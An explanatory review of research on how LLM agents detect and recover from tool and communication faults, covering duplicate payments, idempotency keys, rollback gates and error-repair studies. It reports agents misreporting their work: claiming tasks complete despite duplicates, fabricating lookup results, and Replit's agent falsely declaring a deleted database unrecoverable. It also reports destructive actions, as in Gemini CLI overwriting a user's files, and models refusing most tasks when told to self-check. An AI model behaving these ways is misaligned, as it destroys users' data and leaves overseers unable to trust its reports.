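When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average. But correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models had started refusing to answer most tasks.

Evidence from developers about stronger models is less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. This result comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the model would notice 240 missing orders. The card also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, in that it more often goes along with instructions to assert a falsehood it considers fairly harmless.

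SilentGuard mostly makes agents report a failure instead of fabricating an answer. With the open-weight models, it also reduced correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the harness rejected some counts that happened to be right. SilentGuard can't detect faults that leave the equation intact, such as a search that matches related words as well as the one requested. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

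Agents did recover when the harness could identify the mistake in the request. Dip and colleagues gave the open-weight models documentation for nine real databases with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a check on requests, the agents used the wrong name, the database ignored it, and 3.5% of their answers were correct. The researchers then had the harness compare each request with the database's published list of parameters and reject any request with an unknown name before sending it. The agents could now respond to an error message, and 70.8% of their answers were correct.

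## Actions whose outcome is unknown

An agent can count the March orders twice without harm, because counting changes nothing. A payment is different. Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to pay a supplier $1,800, and the request times out. As Woo and colleagues point out, a timeout alone doesn't show that the action failed. The agent sees the same message in three different situations:

| What happened | Supplier receives if the agent retries | Supplier receives if the agent stops |
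|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | $1,800 | Nothing |
| The payment went through, but the confirmation got lost | $3,600 | $1,800 |
| The service is still working on the request | $3,600 | $1,800, a little later |

If an agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, it can send the payment service a status query. It can also attach a unique request number, called an idempotency key, so that the service makes at most one payment per number. Or it can reverse an unwanted payment with a compensating action, such as a refund.

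An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, or *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the world and *f* is the action. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $1,800 is not, unless the request carries a number that the payment system uses to recognize and ignore repeats.

| What happened | Status query | Retry with the same number | Refund |
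|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | Finds nothing, so a retry is right | Makes the payment | Has nothing to reverse |
| The confirmation got lost | Finds the payment, so stopping is right | Returns the original result | Can reverse a second payment |
| The service is still working | Finds nothing, so a retry looks right but pays twice | Counts as the same payment | Has to wait until the payments appear |

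### Checking before retrying

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action in such cases. Agents did office tasks with six simulated services, including billing and email, while a hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. The instructions said that each action should happen exactly once. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, leaving out a ninth model with incomplete results:

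| What happened | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the response timed out | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The action was still in progress at the timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models nearly always checked whether an action had taken effect before retrying it. This works if it already has, but fails if the request is still in progress, because the agent checks too early. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

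All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying a slow request still created a duplicate. Suppose a request to send an email times out after 30 seconds, the email goes out at second 90, and the search of sent mail runs 120 seconds behind. An agent that knows about the lag waits 120 seconds after the timeout and searches at second 150. The email won't appear until second 210, so the agent finds nothing and sends it again.

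Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent always completes the payment within a time *T* when the original request never arrived. To do this, it must send the payment again before *T* is up. Now suppose the original request is slow and goes through after a delay δ, and the service shows new payments with a lag λ. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it retries, so it retries in both. In the second case, both payments go through and the supplier receives $3,600.

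The proof doesn't apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds plus the lag before checking got 99% of runs right. With delays spread between 40 seconds and two hours, the harness got only 84% right even when the assumed maximum was one hour, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Agents did better when no query could confirm an action's outcome. They duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with about 30% of the non-idempotent actions that a query could confirm. Without a query, the stronger models usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. The operator also took 15 simulated minutes to answer, by which time any slow request had gone through. A real operator who checked immediately might miss a slow request, as the agents did.

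A safeguard can make a model less cautious. In one version, the model was told that the harness would check before allowing any identical retry. With slow requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness's check couldn't detect an unfinished request either.

Hidden automatic retries protect agents well from short outages when the agents only read data, but they did the most damage here. With these retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the program repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem.

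The owner may not hear about any of this. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Choosing and keeping a request number

In the original set-up, only billing and one social media service accepted request numbers. When Li added support for them to every action that wasn't already idempotent, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for slow requests and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. None of the 432 retries that reused the original number caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates from slow requests came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a number or changed the number for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

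A harness can avoid such mistakes by generating the number itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses this formula:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

A hash turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. Including the time period lets the shop pay the same supplier the same amount again next month. But if the period is one hour, a payment sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 gets two different codes, and the service may pay twice. Two intentional payments of $1,800 to the same supplier within the hour would get the same code, and the supplier would receive only one. Giving each intended payment its own code, and storing that code before sending anything, avoids both problems.

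The wording of a prompt can affect which number a model chooses. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid number in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an extra number a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

### What remains once duplicates are prevented

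Suppose the harness crashes just after the payment goes through. Request numbers prevent a second $1,800 payment to the supplier, but when the harness restarts, it has no record of whether the first one went through. It can't safely mark the invoice as paid or tell the owner the job is done.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separated these two problems by removing parts of a harness one at a time. The full harness writes each action into a ledger before sending it, attaches a stable number that the receiving service checks, and, after a crash, queries the service to find out which actions took effect, a step called reconciliation. The actions were adding an alert, writing a support ticket and moving a case from one status to another.

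Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action, lost responses and repeated requests, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The trials replayed 96 stored model responses, so they tested the harness and not how a model would reason about the fault. These results, which were the same on both platforms, come from trials in which Xu could confirm the fault. The totals differ because each measure applies to different faults:

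| Harness | Action repeated | Action took effect but has no final ledger entry | Outcome left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Without the ledger steps | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The second row, without reconciliation, most clearly separates repeated actions from unknown outcomes. No action happened twice, but after every crash that followed an action, the harness couldn't tell whether the action had happened. A later set of trials with lost or delayed responses showed the same pattern. The ledger result is partly true by definition, because a harness without a ledger can't complete an entry. The effect on recovery is more informative. Without the ledger steps, the harness reached the right final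 state in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

Not all of the 117 repeated actions were harmful. Xu counts writing the same ticket twice as a repeat, even though the second write leaves the ticket unchanged. In the later trials, these tickets made up about half the repeats. No case was moved to a new status twice in those trials, because the service first checked the old status and rejected the second request. A check like this can partly replace a request number.

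Whether idempotency amounts to recovery depends on what happens to an unfinished action. Li assumes that a service answers a repeated number with the original result, so an agent can find out what happened by resending the request until it gets an answer. Xu's harness instead reports an unfinished action as ambiguous when it receives the request again. Xu's design therefore needs reconciliation, but a harness that still has the number could also resend the request. A crash makes this harder because it erases a number held only in the program's working memory.

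The version with full protection was also slower, handling about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It did not mark an action as finished without a stored record of it, so when Xu made writing that record fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, including some that had taken effect exactly once.

### Going back when the outside world has moved on

Other problems appear only after several actions have succeeded. Suppose an agent booking a trip reserves a hotel and a car and emails the traveller a confirmation, but then the flight booking fails. Restoring a checkpoint wouldn't cancel the reservations or recall the email.

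A compensating action can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but no action can unsend an email. *Atomix*, a system by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), therefore treats actions differently according to whether they can be undone:

- Reversible actions, such as reservations, run at once. If the job fails, Atomix cancels them, starting with the ones that depend on others.
- Actions that the system can hold back, such as some local file changes, wait in a temporary area until the job succeeds.
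- Irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, wait at a gate. The agent receives a message that the action is queued.

In the travel example, the hotel and car companies confirm immediately, but Atomix holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email. If every booking succeeds, it sends the email only once no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive. This wait matters when several agents change the same trip.

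Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with jobs that had to be abandoned, each containing an email that shouldn't go out. They built the rival methods themselves:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods prevented every unwanted email too, but required more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on a person correctly classifying every tool in advance.

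Holding back emails doesn't by itself help an agent finish more tasks. In simulated customer service with GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of a fault on each call, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The other methods completed at most two.

Some uncertainty remains even with a gate. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, Atomix may release the first before the second fails, and it can then only record what happened. The payment can also time out when Atomix releases it, so the system still needs request numbers. If the agent needs the payment's receipt for its next step, a "queued" message doesn't provide it.

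### Cleaning the history

A harness can also clean up the agent's history without changing anything outside it, so that an old mistake doesn't mislead the model. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with a task in which agents fill in a plan, such as a week of meals. They saved 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value and the tool had accepted it. Then they gave each state to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with different versions of the history.

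In the cleaned version, the wrong call and its confirmation disappeared, and a call that entered the correct value took their place. The plan itself still contained the wrong value. In another version, the mistake stayed in the history, and a note named it, gave the correct value and said that the plan was still wrong. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that the model got right:

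| History | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| Cleaned, with the correct value in place of the mistake | 43.7% |
| Original, plus a note without useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note correcting the mistake | 65.8% |

Both the cleaned history and the useful note contained the right answer, but only the note helped. One explanation is that models treat the history as a list of finished work and don't return to an entry that looks done. This can't fully explain the result, because cleaning one entry reduced performance more on the other entries than on the one it changed. The note also appeared to come from the user, which may have given it extra weight. Most runs used all 24 steps, so some of the difference may come from how models divided those steps among entries.

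A second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, is closer to the payment problem. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had written something to a database. They then varied whether the change was really there and whether the history reported success or failure. The two models went on to complete these shares of the tasks:

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
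|---|---|---|
| The change is there | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

A true report was better in both rows, and falsely reporting success did the most harm. A false report of failure can lead the agent to repeat a step that had already succeeded. In the tasks where the step had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. Unlike an ordinary timeout, the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed. Neither experiment tested the entry "outcome unknown", which is the accurate one for a payment that timed out.

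### A folder that was never created

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which attempted to reorganize his files. He reported that it destroyed them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. His technical analysis, as a report in the AI Incident Database summarizes it, gives this sequence:

1. The agent ran a command to create a new folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
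2. It moved the files there one by one. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead.
3. Each file received the same new name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.
4. Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. It tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

According to *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), the agent then wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. This was the agent's guess after the event. The agent also wrote that the files had gone to "an unknown location", but according to Gupta, nearly all of them no longer existed.

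A status query after the first command, such as listing the directory, would have shown that the folder was missing, and the agent could have safely tried to create it again. Checking after the first move would still have saved almost everything, since a single renamed file is easy to rename back. The second move overwrote a file, which no compensating action can restore without a backup. Copying the files and deleting the originals only after checking the copies would have kept every step reversible.

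An agent can also be wrong about whether damage is permanent. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case from the same month in which Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

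## Faults that arise without being injected

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults between agents are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so experimenters have to choose which faults to inject and how often. Other studies have looked at faults that nobody injected, in the code of agent software, in failed runs, and in ordinary runs where the agent sometimes repaired its own errors.

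### Defects in agent software

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (March 2026) examines bugs in 40 popular public repositories of agent software written in Python. The researchers collected closed problem reports and accepted code changes, and used GPT-4.1 to remove those that weren't about bugs. They then closely read a sample of 385 from the remaining 13,602, developing their fault categories as they read, as Jia and colleagues did with their logs.

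| Category | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and environment | 72 | A required library doesn't support the installed version of Python |
| Input interpretation | 59 | A function returns nothing where the program expects a pair of values |
| Connection to the language model | 48 | The software counts tokens differently from the model's provider |
| Failure handling | 47 | A deletion goes wrong, but the error never reaches the user |
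| Agent lifecycle and state | 38 | A faulty stopping rule keeps the agent running |
| Files, databases and other resources | 21 | A wrongly configured database makes a search fail |
| External access | 19 | A request crashes because the credentials are missing |
| Tool invocation | 11 | The program sends a tool arguments it doesn't support |
| Memory management | 8 | A screenshot's file path is too long for the operating system to save |
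| Five other categories | 47 | A monitoring page shows the wrong time |

These counts add up to 370 rather than 385, so shares calculated from them are approximate. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another expected. Changes in the outside libraries the software depends on were second, at 21.9%.

Jia and colleagues compiled their list of 15 faults from a review of earlier evaluations, benchmarks and failure studies. It overlaps with the repository study's list on malformed tool calls, memory and overfull contexts, but not on much else. Installation and build errors are the largest category in the repository study, with 60 of its 352 symptoms, but have no counterpart among the 15 faults. These errors prevent an agent from starting, so it can't recover from them.

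Conversely, the repository categories have no obvious place for a hallucinated fact, blind trust in another agent or a vague request. Such faults may still be common, since the researchers kept only problems with evidence of a fix, and a programmer can't fix a vague request by changing the code. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 122 said that the categories broadly matched their experience. But one pointed out that many failures involve output that "looks correct but is logically wrong", and another that the biggest problems in multi-agent systems come from coordination. These problems are closer to the faults that Jia and colleagues injected.

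Some of the repository defects help explain how the faults in earlier experiments could arise. The 47 failure-handling defects include code that suppresses error messages, which turns an explicit fault into a silent one before it reaches the agent. In another case, a wrong setting made an agent's whole pipeline run several times and duplicate its tool calls, so an agent can repeat an action even when the network and the model both work properly.

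The proportions of injected faults are harder to justify than the kinds. Rabanser and colleagues made 30% of their injected faults timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network failures. In the repository study, network problems account for only 17 of the 352 symptoms. Neither set of figures measures how often a running agent encounters each fault, and the repository counts underrepresent short-lived faults, as the mined MCP incidents do.

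*Aegis* (2025) injects errors but models them on 14 kinds of failure that other researchers had found in more than 150 real logs. This makes the kinds of error more realistic, but the logs all came from failed runs, so they provide little evidence about the errors that agents survive.

### Where failed runs go wrong

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to each failure. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer questions. Claude read each log in full and filled in a form about the fault, its consequences and any evidence against it.

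In the Who&When runs, the fault typically arose 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. This gap was typically only five or six steps, but it could be as long as 126.

Most of the faults came from the agents themselves. In 40 of the 95 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 25, it made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed, and in 10 it misread or dropped an observation. Only eight runs began with a fault in a tool interface or the environment, where most of the tool experiments inject their faults. The tasks ran in sandboxes and affected no outside system, so agents working with real payment services or crowded databases would probably meet more tool faults.

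The logs often contained evidence that could have exposed the fault:

| What happened | Runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Something in the log contradicted the error before the failure | 68 |
| The contradiction was already there when the fault entered | 32 |
| An agent acted on the contradiction | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
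| An agent, tool or checker flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| Some response followed, usually a retry or a new plan | 34 |
| The response removed the whole error | 0 |

In one of the 19 acknowledged cases, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When a response failed, the agent had typically made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused it to loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

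In a run from outside this set, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It overlooked two observations that contained evidence of what was wrong.

The zero in the last row is largely a result of how Wang and colleagues selected the runs. They used only failed runs and recorded the fault that caused each failure, which excluded any error the agent had completely repaired. In 11 of the Who&When runs, people had previously marked a step before the fault Wang and colleagues identified as the decisive mistake. Most of these steps were real errors that the agents went on to repair, but this method doesn't count those repairs.

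The same selection affects the 68 runs with contradicting evidence. If agents in other runs noticed such evidence and used it well, those runs probably succeeded and never entered the collection. The test for evidence is also looser than the one used by He and colleagues, who count only sources at least as authoritative as the faulty one and separate early evidence from late. The contradiction was present from the start of the fault in only 32 runs.

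Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after a restore. Both judgments come from reading the logs, since nobody reran the agents. No human checked Claude's labels either, although Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 Who&When runs.

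Who&When includes 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgment, showed that 26 of them ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the agent in charge crashed. In 25 of these, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the one in charge for 21 of those 25 failures. A refusal by the model's provider isn't among Jia and colleagues' 15 faults, and it would be easy to miss in any test that checks only the final answer.

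### Errors that agents repair unaided

Collections of only failed runs can't show how often agents recover. Some collections with injected faults have the same limitation by design. For instance, *Diagnosing with Insights* injects errors into successful runs and keeps only the cases in which the task then fails.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary runs, both successful and unsuccessful. Their dataset, ReInBench, published in October 2026, contains 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors. Agents repaired 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help.

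Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. They counted an error as repaired at the first step in the log where the problem was gone. In one web task, the agent had to enter a departure airport but clicked the browser's address bar instead. It typed "SEA" there, noticed the mistake a step later, and three steps after that reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

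| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Unrepaired errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

The last column is calculated from the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 but also made more of them, so the two left about the same number unrepaired. A higher repair rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer unrepaired errors.

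The three desktop agents together repaired 54.8% of their errors, compared with 32.8% for the web agent. This doesn't show that errors are harder to repair in web tasks, because the web runs also used a different model and harness. Their logs contain no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm repairs visible only on the screen. In any run, the agent also has less time to repair an error made near the end, and the error counts as unrepaired if the run ends first.

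The median repair took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents usually noticed an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to correct it varied more. In 172 cases, the log showed a repair but no clear point at which the agent recognized the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, then choose the right product without mentioning an error.

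Which errors an agent can repair depends on more than the task. Of the desktop tasks on which at least one of the three models repaired all its errors, 52.9% were tasks where only one model did so, and 7.8% were tasks where all three did.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs during a run. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. This could be learning, but some types of error may also be easier to repair. If typing in the wrong field is always easy to fix, an agent will fix it both times. It would be better to compare the 76.0% with the repair rate for later errors of the same type in runs where the agent had not repaired the first one. The 613 pairs of errors are also not independent, since a run with ten repaired errors contributes 45 pairs.

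### Repair and task success

Of the 1,259 runs, 727 contained at least one error. Their success depended strongly on how many of the errors the agent had repaired:

| Errors repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Success was three times as likely when every error was repaired, but task difficulty could explain this pattern, because easy tasks may be easier to finish and also contain errors that are easier to repair.

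Runs with repaired errors could succeed more often even if repair made no difference, because an easier task can make both repair and success more likely. Suppose there are 100 easy runs and 100 hard runs, each with one error. Agents repair 80% of the errors and complete 70% of the tasks in the easy runs, but repair only 20% and complete 10% in the hard runs. If repair has no effect on success, the repaired group contains 80 easy runs and 20 hard ones, and 58 of these 100 succeed (80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.1). The unrepaired group contains 20 easy runs and 80 hard ones, and 22 succeed. These invented numbers are close to the real 60.0% and 20.6%. A more capable model could have the same effect as an easier task.

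The low figure for partial repair probably also reflects which runs fall into that group. A run can only have "some" errors repaired if it has at least two, whereas a run in either of the other groups may have just one. The partial-repair group therefore probably contains more of the troubled runs, so the figures of 18.0% and 20.6% don't show that partial repair is useless or harmful.

Repair surely matters for some errors, since an agent that never enters the airport in the right field can't find the flight. Other errors are harmless, which is presumably why a fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded. To measure the effect of repair, an experimenter would have to stop a run just after an error, copy it, and continue one copy with the error repaired and the other with the error left in place.

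### Waiting or intervening

When a program monitoring an agent detects an error, it can wait or intervene, for example by giving the agent advice or calling a person. Waiting wastes time and may let the error spread. Intervening uses resources and can disrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem itself.

The repair times suggest waiting two steps before intervening. Out of 100 errors in desktop tasks, the agents eventually repair about 55, at least 27 of them within two steps. They repair at most 28 of the remaining 73, so the chance of an unaided repair falls from about 55% at first to 38% or less for errors still open after two steps. Waiting makes less sense if the next step might be a payment or a deletion.

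Duan and colleagues tried to predict at the moment of the error whether the agent would repair it. Their predictor, ReCoF, receives the goal and up to five of the most recent steps, ending with the error. It combines classifiers trained on earlier errors with the opinion of a language model. They tested it on 238 errors from desktop tasks that it had not seen in training. The second column of results, which follows from the published rates, shows how accurate it would be to predict a repair every time:

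| Model that made the errors | Errors | Always predict repair | ReCoF's accuracy | Unrepaired errors it identified | Predictions of "unrepaired" that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 56% | 74% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 63% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55 | 67% | 77% | 59% | 71% |

ReCoF does better than always predicting a repair, but about three in ten of its warnings would interrupt an agent that was going to recover. It also misses between a quarter and two-fifths of the lasting errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking a language model gave almost the same accuracy (76%). The test supplied the location of each error, which a program monitoring a live agent would have to find first.

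The predictor may do well partly because it recognises difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in programs that predict whether a whole run will fail. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

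In one example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.90 overall, without using any information from the individual run. Within either task it scores exactly 0.5, because all ten attempts receive the same number. On real data, early predictors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task by the same model. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

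These figures concern whether whole runs fail, so they don't apply directly to ReCoF, which predicts whether a single error will be repaired. But ReInBench has only one attempt per model at each task, so it can't separate the two sources of skill either. Knowing that a task is hard may still be useful for deciding where to send help.

A more basic difficulty is that help won't necessarily fix an error the agent won't repair alone. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of repairing error A alone and 25% with advice, while for error B the chances are 50% and 90%. Using predictions of unaided repair to decide where to help would favor A, although advice would raise the chance of repair eight times as much for B. Duan and colleagues didn't test an intervention, so their results can't show whether acting on ReCoF's predictions would help agents complete more tasks.

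Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, ran the kind of paired experiment this question needs. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in a text simulation. A quarter of the way through, the harness showed it an outdated observation, a blank one or the correct one. The researchers then continued from the same state with and without a "refresh", which fetched the current observation. They called it a rescue if the refresh turned a failure into a success, and a harm if it did the reverse:

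average effect = share of runs rescued − share of runs harmed

An average gain of five percentage points could therefore mean that refreshing rescued 5% of runs and harmed none, or that it rescued 25% and harmed 20%. Xiao and colleagues used the paired results to train a program that refreshes only when the expected benefit outweighs the risk. On 300 new runs, it raised the number of successes from 211 to 220 (70.33% to 73.33%) and never interrupted a run with a correct observation. Seven of the nine additional successes came from the 75 runs whose observations were most outdated. However, Xiao and colleagues injected the errors in this experiment, so nobody has yet made the same comparison for the errors in ReInBench.

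## What brings recovery about: structure, rules, prompts, reasoning and outside information

A comparison with and without help, like the one Xiao and colleagues made, can also show what an agent's own recoveries depend on. Suppose the shop's agent asks for the orders from "March", the query tool replies that the month must be a number, and the agent sends 3. A fixed rule rejected the call, the error message brought in information from outside the model, and the model's reasoning produced the new call. The log alone can't show which of these the recovery needed. To find out, an experimenter has to take one away:

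contribution of a source = success rate with the source − success rate without it

Contributions measured by removing one component at a time don't add up to the total benefit. If the harness retries failed calls and the model would have retried them anyway, removing either changes nothing. If a recovery needs both a check that detects missing rows and a second tool that can count them, removing either loses the whole benefit, so it is counted twice.

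### Four tiers, four sets of faults

Jia and colleagues report these results for MetaGPT in their four tiers, where "mechanism" means the system's structure:

| Tier | Faults | Responded | Corrected the fault when it responded | Solvable tasks still solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Wrong argument or call format | At least 85% | 100% | Over 90% |
| Rule | Repeated, circular or misdirected messages | 100% | 100% | Over 93% |
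| Prompt | Unclear role, blind trust | 100% | 2% to 16% | 0% to 32% |
| Reasoning | False statements, contradictory or vague requests | 100% | Low | 0% to 45% |

The table reflects how hard the faults are more than what each tier can do, because each tier faced different faults and Jia and colleagues didn't switch any tier off. Ordinary code looks far better than prompts or reasoning here, but its syntax checks didn't involve interpreting vague requests.

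### Structure

Structure helps when it gives information a second route, such as a shared message pool, or a second reader, such as a critic. *When Messages Go Wrong* isolates the effect of a second route. It tests three arrangements of agents on 100 tasks in shopping, website administration, forum use, software repair and office work.

In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat arrangement keeps this chain and adds a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent. The sequential arrangement is therefore the flat one with the direct line removed, and the difference between them shows what the line contributes:

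| Fault | Gain from the direct line, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The request to the worker is lost | At most 0.5 |
| A tool result on its way to the worker is lost | At most 0.7 |
| The worker's evidence for the verifier is lost | 66.5 |
| The worker's evidence for the verifier is altered | 42.3 |

The line starts at the worker, so it can't help if the worker never received the request or the tool result. It also carries evidence copied before the injector interferes, so the large gains depend on a second route that is guaranteed to be free of faults. In a smaller test where the fault reached both routes, all 18 runs failed.

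Across all the faults, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of the tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* found a hierarchy the most robust structure and a simple chain the least, but its hierarchy was built differently. It has one agent above two others that exchange messages, so one of the two can catch the other's mistake. The hierarchy that completed 3.2% has a single supervisor and a single worker, and nothing replaces a message lost between them. The number of independent routes between agents probably predicts fault tolerance better than the name of the arrangement.

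A second route can also hide a fault, which is the usual drawback of masking. In one test, every flat run finished its task, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of them.

### Rules

MetaGPT's messaging code delivers messages only to agents that subscribe to the sender's role, removes duplicates and detects cycles. These rules stopped every surplus message that Jia and colleagues injected. The agents therefore presumably received the same input as in a fault-free run, so the loss of up to 7% of tasks is probably ordinary variation between runs. Losses of a few percent under MetaGPT's other faults may also be ordinary variation.

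In *When Messages Go Wrong*, by contrast, 80.2% of 15,882 communication faults ended in a failed task. Most of the difference comes from the kind of fault. MetaGPT received too many messages, and a filter can discard the surplus. The agents in this paper had messages that were missing, late, out of date, altered or cut short, and a filter can't supply a missing message.

Grading was also strict in some workflows, where a run failed if the required evidence didn't reach the deciding agent, even if the answer was right. This happened in one forum task. The 80.2% also includes tasks that would have failed without any fault.

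The two experiments agree on duplicate messages. In a separate test of protective measures, no run succeeded when the injector lost or duplicated a request, but all succeeded once the harness resent lost requests and suppressed duplicates. The MetaGPT experiment did not compare runs with and without its protective measures in this way. The harness needs both rules because a resent request may be a second copy of one that already arrived.

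Rules in the network also stop some faults before they reach any agent. Of 3,600 runs with a disturbed network, 36.0% showed no symptom in the agents' messages. Duplicated network packets didn't become duplicated messages, and damaged packets mostly had no visible effect. However, automatic retries consistently produced duplicate requests, so a rule that handles one fault can cause another.

Rules work well when a fault has a recognisable form, but a message that is still valid text after losing three evidence fields has no such form. Among failures with complete detection records, 76.2% of those caused by partial messages gave no immediate signal, compared with none of those caused by missing evidence.

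### Prompts

Jia and colleagues counted every corrupted instruction as triggering a response, so the 100% activation rate for prompts doesn't measure detection. The correction rate of 2% to 16% is more informative. An experimenter could measure what a prompt contributes by keeping the corrupted instruction and running the system with and without a protective instruction, such as "Check every message against the user's request."

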